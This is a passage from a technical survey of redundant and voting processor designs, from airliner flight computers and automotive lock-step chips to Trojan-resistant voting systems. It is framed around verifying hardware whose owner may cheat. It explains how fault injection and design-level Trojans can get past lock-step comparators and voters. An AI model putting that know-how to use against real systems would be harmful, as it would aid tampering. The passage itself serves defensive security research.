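Lala and Harper describe an early Boeing concept with twelve processors and programs in three languages, Occam, Ada and C. Boeing reduced this to nine processors and Ada alone. According to Ashmore and colleagues, separate teams on an earlier project, the 7J7, had needed to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Yeh gave a further reason in a 777 paper quoted by Bernd, a contributor to a pilots' forum. In Boeing's experience, most errors came from wrong or misread requirements. Close contact between engineers and programmers helps to correct these errors,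 and keeping the teams apart prevents that contact.

Accounts differ on how isolated the 777's software teams were. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for each lane, while Bernd writes that Boeing tried isolated teams and then gave them up. Ashmore and colleagues attribute most of the dissimilarity to the processors and compilers. If the requirements specify the wrong response to a situation, all nine lanes can compute that response correctly and agree on it.

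NASA gave the Space Shuttle a fifth computer with the same hardware as its four main ones but separately written software. The crew could switch to it by hand. This backup protected against a programming error in the main computers but not against a design flaw in the processor that all five used.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, used two types of flight control computer with different processors, manufacturers and software. Ashmore and colleagues describe an A320 whose two computers of one type contained parts from a substandard batch. When the air conditioning failed, both computers overheated and failed, and the other type took over. The shared flaw was in the components rather than the design, and different sourcing protected the aircraft.

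### How common causes limit the gain from extra units

Reliability engineers often express the problem as a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a unit's failures that come from a common cause and affect all the units at once. If a unit fails with probability Q, the common part is βQ and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. A two-of-three system then fails with a probability of about:

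3[(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

With Q = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 2.7 in a million and the second is 50 in a million. Common causes therefore produce about 95% of the system's failures, although they produce only 5% of each unit's.

| Units, with majority voting | Failures per million, β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 |

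At β = 5%, going from three units to five hardly reduces failures, while keeping three units and lowering β to 1% cuts them by three-quarters. Adding units can never improve on a single unit by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%. The average failure rates for one program and for three in Knight and Leveson's experiment correspond to a β of roughly 5% or 6%.

The beta factor is cruder than Eckhardt and Lee's model because it assumes that a common cause disables every unit. In the experiment, most shared failures affected only a few of the 27 programs, so a vote among more programs could have corrected some of them.

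Engineers cannot measure a typical β for sabotage from past failures. If an attacker alters a design that all the units share, every resulting failure affects all of them, so β is 100%. The formula then gives Q, the same as for a single unit.

### What "independently sourced" requires

To judge whether processors are independent, a buyer has to determine how many of them each supplier could alter. If a system acts when k of its n processors agree, a supplier that can alter k of them can force a wrong action. With two-of-three voting, therefore, no two processors should share a supplier at any stage of design or manufacture unless the buyer can check that supplier's work.

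Shared suppliers are easy to overlook because different processors can share them at different stages of production. Suppose processors A and B contain the same licensed core, B and C come from the same factory, and A and C run firmware from the same compiler. No single supplier can alter all three processors, but the core designer, the factory and the compiler's developer can each alter two.

Processors whose outputs must match need a common specification of what to compute. Even processors with different designs share that specification, so people have to review it. To run the same machine code, the processors also need the same instruction set, the list of commands a processor can execute. Boeing avoided this requirement on the 777 by compiling the aircraft's software separately for each type of processor.

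Many chip makers license the design of a chip's core, the part that executes instructions, instead of creating their own. NXP, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments, for example, all sell small processors with cores from Arm, a British company, so chips from all three brands may contain the same design. Buyers can avoid this with RISC-V, an open instruction set for which several groups have designed their own cores. These cores can run the same code without sharing a circuit design, although buyers still have to check that no core derives from another.

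Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of the commercial software that engineers use to turn a design into a chip layout. Hamlet and colleagues warn that even trusted design processes use commercial tools and purchased circuit designs. Three independent chip designers may therefore use the same program for the same step. Open-source tools, available mainly for older manufacturing processes, can provide an alternative.

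The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the fastest chips, but a small processor can use older technology, which factories in the United States, Europe, Taiwan, China and elsewhere offer. If the designs differ, sharing a factory is also less dangerous than sharing a core. An attacker at the factory has to work out a separate change for each design and make the changes act together, whereas an altered core design carries the same Trojan into every chip that uses it.

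After manufacture, a packaging company encloses the chip and connects it to the pins or contacts that link it to the circuit board. Large contractors such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China do this for many chip makers. Chips from different factories may therefore pass through the same plant, where someone could replace a chip or add another one inside the package.

Firmware is the software built into a device, including the code that starts the processor. Different chip makers may use the same open-source libraries, and two families of compilers, GCC and LLVM, produce much of the firmware for small processors. The processors also run the same program by design, so if it contains malicious instructions, every uncompromised processor will carry them out and the vote will be unanimous. Using different processors protects against a compromised processor but not against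 a malicious program, so someone still has to check the program.

Suppliers with no common products can also be under the legal power of the same government. Intel, Motorola and AMD, which made the 777's three processors, were all American companies. That matters little for an airliner, but rival states that check each other's hardware would have to count a common government as a shared origin.

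## 1990s to 2026: lock-step cores in cars and in security chips

The Boeing 777 airliner carries nine processors of three types. Carmakers need something cheaper, and commonly use chips with two copies of one processor core running in lock-step. Designers of security chips later adopted the same arrangement to detect tampering.

### Functional safety and its levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that tries to stop electronic malfunctions from hurting people. Its general standard, IEC 61508, appeared in 1998, and the car industry's version, ISO 26262, followed in 2011. Infineon's *32-bit TriCore AURIX TC3xx microcontroller*, the German company's guide to one of its car chip families, explains how engineers apply these standards. They list the hazards a malfunction could cause. For each hazard in a car, they estimate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation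 where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it.

These estimates determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. IEC 61508 has Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Evolving safety systems* (Stroud, 2018) gives the example of a car's brakes, which need the highest level, and the motors in the driver's seat, which need a lower one. At higher levels, the system must detect a larger share of its own faults. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 also sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation.

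Both standards distinguish random faults, such as a bit flipped by radiation, from systematic ones, which are mistakes in design or manufacture. Engineers try to prevent systematic faults through careful development and review. They cannot prevent every random fault, so they add circuits to detect them, such as lock-step cores. A lock-step pair checks itself continuously, whereas a core without a lock-step partner has to interrupt its work regularly to run self-test software.

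### How a dual-core lock-step chip works

Arm's *Cortex-M33 Dual Core Lockstep* (2017) gives an example design for a small processor. It has a main core, a redundant core of the same design, and comparators. They work as follows:

1. At power-on, a reset gives every register, the small stores inside a core, the same value in both cores.
2. Each input goes directly to the main core. It also goes through two one-cycle delays to the redundant core, which therefore receives it two cycles later.
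3. Both cores carry out the same instructions, but only the main core's outputs reach the rest of the chip.
4. The main core's outputs pass through three one-cycle delays on their way to the comparators, and the redundant core's outputs pass through one. This lines them up again.
5. If the outputs differ, the comparators raise an error signal, which stays on until a reset or a control circuit clears it.

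The first step matters because designers often save power and space by leaving some registers out of the reset. This is harmless in a single core if the software writes to those registers before reading them. In a lock-step pair, the leftover values can differ between the cores, and if the difference reaches an output, it causes a false alarm. For a similar reason, the design ignores the comparators for the first three cycles after power-on, when the delay circuits do not yet hold real data.

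Suppose the main core sends "write 12 to address 400" in cycle 100. The redundant core sends the same request in cycle 102, and both versions reach the comparators in cycle 103. If the main core had wrongly sent 13, the memory would have received the wrong number three cycles before the comparators could detect it. At 100 MHz, that delay is 30 billionths of a second, far too short for a brake or a steering motor to move. But a chip that has released a secret key or a digital signature cannot take it back. The Australian prototype avoided this problem by voting before any request reached the memory.

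Arm's example ends at the error signal, and the chip's designer has to decide what happens next. The chip usually resets, according to *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (Doran and Lang, 2021). In a car, it may also have to enter a safe state, in which it can do no harm. Infineon's chips have an emergency stop that puts selected output pins into a preset state without waiting for software. Microchip's *Functional Safety Concept* describes a similar error controller in a family of small lock-step chips for uses up to ASIL C and SIL 2.

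A safe state protects people, but the device no longer does its job. Infineon rates its lock-step chips at a "hardware fault tolerance" of zero, which means a single fault can end the safety function even if the chip detects it.

A broken comparator is dangerous because it may fail to report that the cores disagree. Arm therefore recommends two comparators, either of which can signal an error. Infineon's chips test their comparators continuously in the background by feeding them deliberate errors and checking that they respond.

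The comparators cover only the parts that the designer has duplicated, so they cannot catch a wrong value that a shared part gives to both cores. The two cores normally share one memory, because a second would take up too much of the chip. Designers protect the memory with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits with each item of data and can typically correct one wrong bit and detect two. In Infineon's chips the system timer also has no second copy, so software has to compare it with another timer.

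### Why the second core runs late and has a different layout

A dip in the supply voltage can disturb both cores at once. If they are executing the same instruction, they may produce the same error, and the comparators will detect no difference. If the redundant core runs two cycles behind the main core, the dip hits them at different points in their work. Even if both produce errors, these are unlikely to match once the outputs are realigned.

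A different physical layout helps for a similar reason. Two cores with the same layout have the same weak points in the same places, and if they lie side by side, a local hot spot or a particle of radiation can affect both. In Texas Instruments' TMS570, the second core is mirrored, rotated and placed at least 100 micrometres from the first, according to Electronic Specifier's *Safety critical MCUs what if things go wrong*.

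Both measures are meant to lower the beta factor, the share of failures that affect all units at once. They do not eliminate it, since both cores usually share a clock and power supply. Infineon's chips therefore compare the main clock with an independent backup clock and raise an alarm if a supply voltage is too high or too low.

### Three cores and resynchronisation

In *A Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) ARM Cortex-R5 Processor* (2016), Iturbe, Venu and colleagues described a version of an Arm car processor with a third core. They wanted a processor for self-driving cars and telecom satellites that would keep working after an error. The three cores share their memories, and on every cycle a voter passes on the majority output. A separate circuit detects whether one core disagrees with the other two.

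The disagreeing core then holds wrong values in its registers and would go on making errors. To bring it back into step, the processor resynchronises all three:

1. An interrupt makes each core write out its registers and its place in the program.
2. The voter passes the majority version to a protected memory.
3. A reset clears all three cores, including any errors hidden inside them.
4. The cores read the saved state back and resume at the point where they stopped.

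The software does not need to do anything, and the processor can postpone the process if the cores are busy with an urgent task. In the meantime, the two good cores keep the output correct. If all three outputs differ, the processor goes into a safe state.

Resynchronisation takes 1,832 cycles with the cache (a small, fast memory) on and 2,391 with it off, or about 1.8 and 2.4 microseconds at 1 GHz. Iturbe and colleagues claim less than 2 microseconds, which holds only with the cache on. The voter and its supporting circuits are about 18% of the size of one core and do not lower the processor's top speed. An earlier attempt to protect an Arm core from within, by adding redundant registers, cut its top speed to 30% of the original.

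Iturbe and colleagues warn that a malfunction in the voting unit could let errors through undetected or restore all three cores to a wrong state. For satellites, they planned to make this unit with a radiation-resistant process and the cores with ordinary technology.

Resynchronisation restores a healthy core after a transient fault has corrupted its state. A core with a hardware Trojan also gets correct values back, but its circuit is still altered, so it can misbehave again after rejoining the group.

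Rogenmoser, Tortorella and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Modular Redundancy*, made recovery faster. They designed a cluster of 12 small cores for satellites. The cores can work singly, in pairs or in groups of three. In the first recovery method, software saves and restores the cores' state, much as in Arm's method. In the second, extra registers with error-correcting codes record the state on every cycle, so a recent correct version is always available.

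| Design | Cycles to recover | Time to recover | Extra circuitry, apart from the cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iturbe and colleagues, cache on | 1,832 | 1.8 microseconds | 18% of one core |
| Rogenmoser and colleagues, software method | 363 | 0.84 microseconds | 1.3% of the 12-core cluster |
| Rogenmoser and colleagues, hardware method | 24 | 0.06 microseconds | 9.4% of the 12-core cluster |

A pair of cores can also recover if it saves an earlier state. Rogenmoser and colleagues describe CEVERO, a research design that saves a copy of the registers whenever its two cores agree. After a mismatch, both cores return to the last copy and try again, which takes 40 cycles. The copy leaves out part of each core's state, so recovery can be incomplete. Retrying helps only if the cause has gone away, because a permanent fault or a Trojan that stays active can produce the same mismatch every time.

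### Turning lock-step on and off

Lock-step uses two or three cores to do the work of one. Rogenmoser and colleagues measured the slowdown on a matrix multiplication. Their cluster reached 1,160 million operations a second with its cores working separately, 617 million with them in lock-step pairs and 414 million in lock-step groups of three.

Split-lock designs let the owner choose when to accept the overhead of lock-step. Arm's Cortex-A76AE, a fast processor for self-driving cars, can start up with its cores either locked together or independent. Stroud suggests that if one core of a locked pair begins to fail, the system could take it out of service and continue on the other with reduced protection. In the satellite cluster, a program can switch modes as it runs, in fewer than 400 cycles. A satellite might lock its cores during a change of orbit and separate them to process images.

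Cores that have been working separately are harder to keep in step. Many processors use a record of earlier branches to predict which way a program will branch next. Doran and Lang built a prototype whose cores could join a voting group on request, and found that these records differed from core to core. A wrong prediction slows a core down, so healthy cores can drift out of step. Doran and Lang suggest using fixed predictions instead. Processors from different makers have the same problem on a larger scale.

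In a device that has to resist sabotage, the switch that turns lock-step on or off is part of the trusted computing base, because anyone who controls it can disable the protection without tampering with either core.

### Diverse lock-step

Some designers make the two cores differ in more than layout. Infineon's product brochure *AURIX 32-bit microcontrollers for automotive and industrial applications* describes "diverse lockstep", in which both cores run the same software but the second core's circuits are a transformed version of the first's. This makes a disturbance less likely to cause the same error in both.

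In *Diverse Lockstep Technology in MCUs for Enhanced ADAS Safety and Security*, an article written for Infineon, Khokha (2024) instead describes two cores that have different architectures and carry out different instructions. The brochure's version is more plausible, because Infineon elsewhere describes comparing the cores cycle by cycle, and cores with different instructions would rarely produce matching outputs on each cycle. Khokha also claims that the diversity makes the chips harder to hack, but offers no test of this.

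Lock-V, a research design from the University of Minho in Portugal, pairs cores with different architectures. One version combines an Arm Cortex-A9 with a 64-bit RISC-V core, and another combines an Arm Cortex-M3 with a 32-bit RISC-V core. Because their instruction sets differ, each core needs its own compiled version of the program. After an error, software returns both cores to an earlier state. The researchers built Lock-V to cope with radiation and common-cause failures. They tested it by flipping bits in the processors' registers, but did not test it against Trojans.

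The Lock-V cores cannot match instruction by instruction, so Lock-V has to compare their results. Doran and Lang call this kind of arrangement "loosely coupled". Each processor keeps its own clock and memory, so the processors can use different hardware and software. The system can sometimes continue in a reduced mode after an error, but it needs more memory and may take longer to detect errors.

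### The 2017 fault-injection study

Fault injection is an attack in which someone with access to a chip disturbs it as it runs, to make it skip a check or reveal data. Lock-step chips detect disturbances, so it was natural to hope that they would also resist these attacks. According to InfoconDB's *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*, the abstract of a 2017 conference talk, people commonly thought that lock-step would prevent them, although the requirements for ASIL D do not mention security.

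Wiersma and Pareja tested this in 2017 on two modern microcontrollers with the ASIL-D rating, which Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) identify as chips with PowerPC processors. Wiersma and Pareja first measured how the chips responded to injected faults in a laboratory setup. They then tried a more realistic attack on the debugging interfaces, which engineers use to inspect a chip and which makers normally lock before sale.

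The chips' safety mechanisms did not protect them adequately in either setup. Each setup took about a week to prepare, but once the researchers had found the right settings, they could repeat an attack in less than an hour. They concluded that the mechanisms behind the highest safety rating do not ensure security by themselves, and that chips need additional countermeasures.

Fault injection requires physical access, so many car makers had paid little attention to it. Wiersma and Pareja answered that an attacker can take one chip apart at leisure and use its contents, such as software or keys, to prepare a remote attack on others. In AI verification, the need for physical access is an even weaker argument for ignoring fault injection, because the hardware's owner may have a reason to cheat and keeps the device in its own building.

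Two chips are a small sample, and other lock-step chips may resist better. But the result is to be expected given the assumptions behind the safety rating. Infineon's guide requires a system to stay safe if two independent faults occur, in the strictest case typically 12 to 24 hours apart, and treats more than two as very improbable. This is reasonable for radiation and wear, because no one chooses where or when they cause faults.

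An attacker can choose both, and can keep trying. Suppose a disturbance gets past the comparators once in 10,000 times. If disturbances happen by accident once a year, a car's owner can ignore the risk. An attacker who causes one disturbance a second will succeed after about three hours on average. A reset after each failed attempt protects a driver, but it also lets an attacker try again.

An attacker can also target parts that are not duplicated. If a fault changes a shared configuration setting and unlocks the debugging interface, both cores may continue to work correctly and agree on every cycle, so the comparators detect no error.

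Car chips now have protection against attackers that is separate from their safety features. Infineon adds a hardware security module to many of its chips. The module is a small processor behind a firewall, with its own memory for keys. Infineon's development process is also certified under ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles.

### Lock-step in open security chips

Designers of security chips have nevertheless adopted lock-step as one defence among several. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a "root of trust", a chip that protects a device's keys and checks whether the device is starting with genuine software. OpenTitan's *Ibex RISC-V Core Wrapper DV document* describes its processor as two Ibex cores in lock-step. Ibex is a small 32-bit RISC-V core maintained by lowRISC, a non-profit company in Britain.

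OpenTitan's designers have in mind the same threat that Wiersma and Pareja tested, a person who holds a finished, genuine chip and tampers with it. The project's hardware guidelines, in a copy published by Open Se Cura, deal mainly with fault injection and with the use of side channels, such as power consumption, to learn secrets. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's pre-silicon security simulation and verification*, its engineers test the design against both kinds of attack in simulation, long before a factory makes the chip.

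Ibex combines lock-step with other checks. Ibex's *Security Features* describes error-correcting codes on the registers, which are an easy target because they cover a fairly large area. The second core checks these codes. To save space, the designers did not duplicate the instruction cache, which has its own codes. If the register check finds an error, Ibex raises a major alert without trying to correct the error. A security chip under attack may do better to stop than to recover and carry on as a satellite should.

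The developers also had to protect the lock-step circuit itself. Until 2024, a single bit turned it on or off. In *Harden lockstep enable against FI*, Nasahl (2024) pointed out that an attacker who held this bit at zero would disable lock-step and then need only one more fault to attack the core. He replaced the bit with a four-bit code.

The lock-step circuit in the open-source core VeeR EL2 can use such a code, representing "true" as 0110 and "false" as 1001. An attacker has to flip all four bits to turn one into the other, and the circuit treats the other 14 combinations as signs of corruption.

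Antmicro, an engineering company, described the lock-step option for this core in April 2026. The second core, or "shadow core", is a copy of the first and runs behind it by a fixed number of cycles, which the chip's designer chooses. Antmicro intended the design to protect against attackers as well as accidents, because someone who alters the main core would have to know the delay and make the same alteration in the shadow core at exactly the right time. This makes an attack harder, but all chips made from one design have the same delay, so an attacker can practise on one and use the result on the rest.

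A wrong value can stay in a register for a long time before it affects an output. VeeR EL2 can therefore compare many of the two cores' registers directly, which reveals the error sooner. As in Arm's example, the lock-step circuit only reports the error. According to CHIPS Alliance's official documentation, *Dual-Core Lockstep (DCLS)*, whoever builds the core into a chip must provide the circuit that responds to it.

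One use Antmicro names for this option is Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chip makers can build into data-centre processors, including AI accelerators. Lock-step could therefore end up in the hardware that AI verification would have to check, though this version uses two copies of the same core.

In February 2026, Nasahl (2026) proposed reducing the delay between the two Ibex cores from two cycles to one, because each cycle of delay needs extra circuits to hold every input and output. With a one-cycle delay, a very short disturbance still hits the cores at different instructions, but one that lasts longer than the delay can reach both at the same instruction.

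### Two cores from one designer

None of this protects against a malicious designer, because a Trojan in the core's design is present in both copies. The delay between the cores does not help. If a secret code in the data triggers the Trojan in the Cortex-M33 example, the code reaches the redundant core two cycles after the main core, so the second Trojan also acts two cycles later. The delays before the comparators, which prevent false alarms, then line up the two wrong outputs, so the comparators detect no difference. The same happens with a Trojan triggered by a counter that starts at reset, since the reset signal also reaches the redundant core two cycles later.

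Lock-step can catch a Trojan that is present in only one of the cores, for example because someone at the factory altered just that core. But both cores are on the same piece of silicon, and a factory that can alter one can usually alter the other, or the comparators. Even one altered core can still leak data through power consumption or stop the device by causing a mismatch.

Diverse lock-step from a single company has the same limitation. According to Infineon's guide, components from one manufacturer can provide the diversity that safety requires. This holds for accidental faults, since two different circuits from one company are unlikely to fail in the same way by chance, but a malicious designer inside the company could put a Trojan into both circuits and make them produce the same wrong output. This would be much harder with cores from unrelated designers, as in Lock-V, because the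 designers would have to collude or an attacker would have to compromise both.

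## 2009 to 2025: voting among processors that may be malicious

From about 2009, security researchers moved beyond lock-step pairs from one designer to systems that use voting among several processors, any of which might contain a hardware Trojan.

### The objection that several processors cost too much

Waksman and Sethumadhavan rejected this approach in 2010 because it requires more design work, reduces speed and uses more power. To show how large design teams are, they cite a chip from STMicroelectronics that needed more than 200 engineers and an Intel Atom processor with 205 functional blocks.

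Anyone who commissions new processors from several designers pays the design cost. A buyer who picks three existing products from different makers pays only for the chips, because the makers spread the cost of design over all their customers. The system still runs slower and uses more power.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed checks inside one processor instead, because its units depend on one another. Suppose a malicious designer alters the decode unit, which interprets instructions, so that it inserts extra ones. The fetch unit signals each instruction it sends to the decode unit, and the execution unit signals each instruction that arrives from it. A monitor compares these signals every cycle and raises an alarm if they differ. The decode unit has no connection to its own monitor, so a designer who can alter only that unit cannot silence the alarm.

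This system, called TrustNet, detects units that do more or less work than they should, such as a memory unit that sends a second copy of the data to another address. An extension called DataWatch also compares a few bits that describe each operation, so it can detect when a "do nothing" instruction has turned into a "store" instruction. In a model based on Sun's OpenSPARC T2 processor, the two systems together needed less than 2 kilobytes of storage per core and did not slow the processor down.

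Neither system can detect a wrong sum. If the arithmetic unit adds 5 and 7 and gets 13, the number and type of operations are still correct, and the only way to find the error is to repeat the addition. Waksman and Sethumadhavan recommended duplicating the vulnerable units, which brings back some of the redundancy they wanted to avoid. They expected these attacks to be rare because the attacker would have to know in advance which programs the processor would run, but an attacker would know this for a small processor with one published program.

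They also assumed that at most one of a company's design teams is corrupt. They conceded that a hostile state might buy out whole teams, but thought a few "bad apples" were more likely. Their checks therefore suit a company that worries about its own staff. A buyer who distrusts the company gains little from them, because the same company designs the units and the monitors.

### SAFER PATH: untrusted processors and a small trusted circuit

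Australia's armed forces need current commercial processors but cannot trace who designed and made them. Certifying a complete trusted processor would take a great deal of work. Beaumont and colleagues therefore proposed SAFER PATH, a design that connects untrusted processors to a small trusted circuit and uses the combination in place of a trusted processor.

They assumed that any processor may contain an undetected Trojan of any kind, which may become active at any time and do anything. They did not consider malicious software.

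Others had already tried parts of this idea. Beaumont and colleagues report that in 2009 McIntyre and colleagues ran different versions of a program on identical cores and adjusted their trust in each core according to its results. In 2010, Newgard and Hoffman ran two processors in lock-step on one programmable chip and compared every instruction. SAFER PATH works with any number of processors and needs only a majority of them to agree.

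The voter controls the serial port and the output pins, as well as access to the memory. A Trojan that corrupts a calculation inside one processor can therefore affect the rest of the device only through that processor's requests, which the other two processors outvote.

Voting does not stop a processor from leaking the data it reads. To limit how much any one processor can read, Beaumont and colleagues move the program from one group, or "bank", of processors to another as it runs:

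1. The program saves the processors' registers in the shared memory, along with the address at which to resume.
2. The processors signal that they are ready to switch. The voter votes on this signal too, so one processor cannot force a switch by itself.
3. The trusted circuit disconnects the bank from the memory, connects another bank chosen pseudo-randomly, and resets all the processors.
4. The new bank starts up, finds the saved address, loads the registers and continues the program.

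The prototype had 30 copies of the Leon3, a 32-bit processor design, in ten banks of three, all sharing one 128-kilobyte memory. The voting and switching circuit used 1,096 lookup tables, the basic logic elements of the programmable chip, and 13 one-bit registers. A single Leon3 used 2,516 lookup tables and 1,221 registers. A circuit with few registers is easier to check. For example, the 40-bit counter that Waksman and Sethumadhavan described as a Trojan's trigger would be hard to hide among 13.

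### What the SAFER PATH tests showed

Beaumont and colleagues imitated Trojans by forcing processors in one bank to misbehave:

- When one processor sent a different request, the other two outvoted it every time and the program continued correctly. The altered processor got back into step at the next instruction or the next reset.
- When two processors sent the same wrong request, the voter passed it on.
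- When all three sent different requests, the voter reset them.
- When the researchers reset one processor in the middle of the program, the other two carried on.

The second result follows from the voting rule. Beaumont and colleagues wrote that the design makes no assumptions about correct behaviour, "only majority behaviour". They also suggested that regular resets might bring back a processor that a Trojan with a timer had shut down. This works only if the reset also clears the Trojan's timer, and the attacker can design the timer to survive a reset.

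To test how well secrets were protected, they ran the first part of AES-128, a standard encryption method. This part expands a 128-bit key into 44 words of 32 bits each, and the program switched banks after every word. According to their records, no processor had access to more than 32 consecutive bits of the expanded key. That count seems to cover only the words a processor produced. AES computes most words of the expanded key from two earlier ones, so a processor must also read those.

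Each of the ten banks also gets an average of 4.4 of the 44 turns, so a Trojan that stores what it reads could gradually collect more of the key. Beaumont and colleagues acknowledged that every bank might contain a processor that leaks everything it reads, and suggested letting programmers decide which bank handles which part of a key. Later researchers divided secrets between chips mathematically, so that no single chip ever holds the whole secret.

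Switching made the key expansion about 2.3 times slower. Voting alone did not reduce throughput, which answers part of Waksman and Sethumadhavan's objection about speed.

Beaumont and colleagues argued that the 30 cores did not need to be diverse, because diversity only serves to keep the same Trojan out of several processors. That is true of the voting circuit, but the design needs processors from independent makers that send identical requests on every cycle, and the prototype did not show that anyone could obtain them.

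### Voting among different types of processor

A year later, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby acknowledged this difficulty in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (2013; "COTS" means commercial off-the-shelf). Variants of one processor with exactly matching timing are hard to find on the market, so they would have to be specially made. Processors with different instruction sets are easy to buy, but they take different numbers of steps to do the same work.

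Under strict synchronisation, as in SAFER PATH, all processors send the same request on the same cycle. Under loose synchronisation, each processor works at its own pace, but all must send the same requests in the same order. The researchers used loose synchronisation in their new design.

Each processor runs its own compiled version of the program from its own local memory. To use the shared memory, it writes a request into a "message box", a small set of registers for an address, data and control signals. The trusted circuit waits until every processor in the group has filled its box. It then votes on the requests, carries out the winning one and returns the same data to all the processors.

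Suppose the program must store 12 at address 400. One processor may reach this point after 50 cycles and another after 300. The faster one waits, and the voter compares the two requests when both have arrived. The voter no longer checks each instruction, so a Trojan can alter a processor's local memory undetected until the error changes a request or the order of requests.

The prototype had 12 processors in four groups. Each group contained a Leon3, a processor called mblite and a tiny one called zpu. These three designs had different instruction sets and different developers, but all 12 processors were again on one programmable chip.

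Compiling every program three times is laborious, so the researchers compiled a BASIC interpreter for each type of processor. All three interpreters then ran the same BASIC program line by line from the shared memory. Finding all prime numbers below 5,000 took 732 seconds on a single zpu and 1,436 seconds on a voting group of three. The program made about 53 million requests to the shared memory. Each request took the zpu about 330 cycles, or 13 microseconds at 25 MHz, so these requests account for almost all the extra time.

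The zpu was the slowest of the three, and the others had to wait for it. Faster processors would take less time, and so would a program that used the shared memory less. Switching between groups added no measurable time, because the program already kept its data in the shared memory. In a second test, the researchers compiled a remote-desktop program directly for each processor and applied voting only to its inputs and outputs. The program ran at an acceptable speed on three processors at 100 MHz.

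The new voter was also small. It used 125 lookup tables for three processors and 557 for twelve. At that rate, it would be as large as one Leon3 at around 54 processors.

In these tests, the voter required all three processors to agree, although the paper also describes majority voting. If one processor reset or sent a request out of order, the whole system halted. The 2012 prototype had kept running in the same situation, so this version protected integrity but reduced availability. Even with majority voting, a compromised processor could stall a loosely synchronised group by never filling its message box. Beaumont and colleagues proposed a time limit, after which the trusted circuit would exclude the late processor. The limit has to be long enough for the slowest honest processor, and an attacker can delay every request by up to that amount.

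### Three complete systems at the University of Virginia

In *TMR*, Li and Skadron (2015) triplicated more of the computer. Each of the three copies had its own Leon3 processor, memory and communication circuits, and the voter compared only what left the system. Unlike SAFER PATH, this arrangement protects against a Trojan in one copy's memory. Li and Skadron used the system to translate messages between a drone's autopilot and a separate unit that monitored the drone's behaviour.

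To imitate a supply-chain attack, they added about 50 lines of code to the design of one copy's network circuit. When the word "attack" arrived in a network message, this Trojan replaced all incoming data with garbage. A single system stopped responding to requests, but the triplicated system kept working and correctly reported which copy was at fault. The Trojan had a realistic trigger, whereas Beaumont and colleagues had forced a processor to misbehave.

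The three copies had the same clock and inputs, but still drifted out of step. Li and Skadron believed this happened because the copies checked for network data at slightly different moments. They solved the problem by adding synchronisation points to the program. Each copy signals a controller when it reaches one, and all three continue once the controller has received all three signals. The system then ran for tens of hours without errors. However, a Trojan that withholds its signal would leave the other two copies waiting, and Li and Skadron describe no time limit on the wait.

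Triplication took up 2.7 to 2.9 times as much of the chip and reduced the maximum clock speed from 110 to 100 MHz. In the version of the system that Li and Skadron called heterogeneous, the three processors shared the Leon3 design and differed only in how they organised their caches. Li and Skadron left processors from different vendors, with different instruction sets, to future work.

### Hecocefta and BFT++

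A later paper from the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Heterogeneous Lock-Step Processors*, describes Hecocefta, a method for keeping two processors with different instruction sets in step on every cycle. Unlike *Lock-V*, Hecocefta is meant to stop attackers as well as accidental faults. If it works well, it would remove the long waits of loose synchronisation and the need for specially made variants of one processor. The paper gives no measurements of the method's speed, size or resistance to attack.

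Those attackers exploit flaws in software. Hecocefta is related to BFT++ (named after "Byzantine fault tolerance"), a method for protecting the controllers of physical machines. Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues (2019) presented BFT++ in *A physics‐based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS* (cyber-physical systems). Redundant controllers usually run the same software, so one malicious input can take over all of them. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that the controllers then show no obvious sign of a fault.

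Mertoguno's *Security, Resilience and Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Physical Systems* explains the defence by dividing an attack into two steps. The attacker first diverts the program from its normal path, then makes it jump to instructions of the attacker's choice. If each controller has a different version of the program, an address that works for the attacker on one controller leads to meaningless instructions on another, which almost certainly crashes. The attack takes over at most one controller, and the crash of another reveals it.

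A backup controller receives the same inputs through a queue, one or two control cycles late. When a main controller crashes, the system empties the queue, which still contains the malicious input, and the backup takes over. This works if:

time to crash ≤ length of the delay ≤ time the machine can go without control − time to recover

A controller that updates its machine 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds per update, or 10 million processor cycles at 1 GHz. Even an input that arrives late in that interval leaves about a million processor cycles for the crash to happen. In an experiment at MITRE, an American research organisation, a vacuum gripper held its load through repeated simulated attacks while a backup took over.

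Rum Raisin, a version of BFT++, uses controllers with different instruction sets. This is a strong form of diversity against software attacks, because machine code for one instruction set does not work on another. Georgia Tech says three Hecocefta cores could implement Rum Raisin on one chip.

BFT++ offers less protection against a hardware Trojan. A Trojan is already inside the processor and does not need to take over the program, so it can act without causing a crash. The method also depends on the machine's inertia to keep it moving safely during a few milliseconds of wrong commands. A processor that approves a transaction or signs a report has no such grace period. Mertoguno adds that an attacker who keeps sending malicious inputs can force repeated recoveries, which may themselves stop the machine from working.

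### Where to put the voters

Hamlet and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories studied voting at a finer scale, among variants of one circuit. Lyons and Vanderkulk had found in 1962 that voting frequently tolerates more random failures than voting once at the end. The Sandia team asked whether this also holds against an attacker.

In their model, a circuit has m components, and each works incorrectly for a small fraction f of all possible inputs. The bad inputs are different in each variant of a component. An attacker who does not know which variants are in use tries one input. With a single copy of the circuit, the chance that at least one component goes wrong is:

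q = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With three variants of the whole circuit and one vote at the end, the chance of a wrong result is 3q² − 2q³, the same formula as for random failures. With three variants of every component and a vote after each, it is:

1 − (1 − 3f² + 2f³)^m

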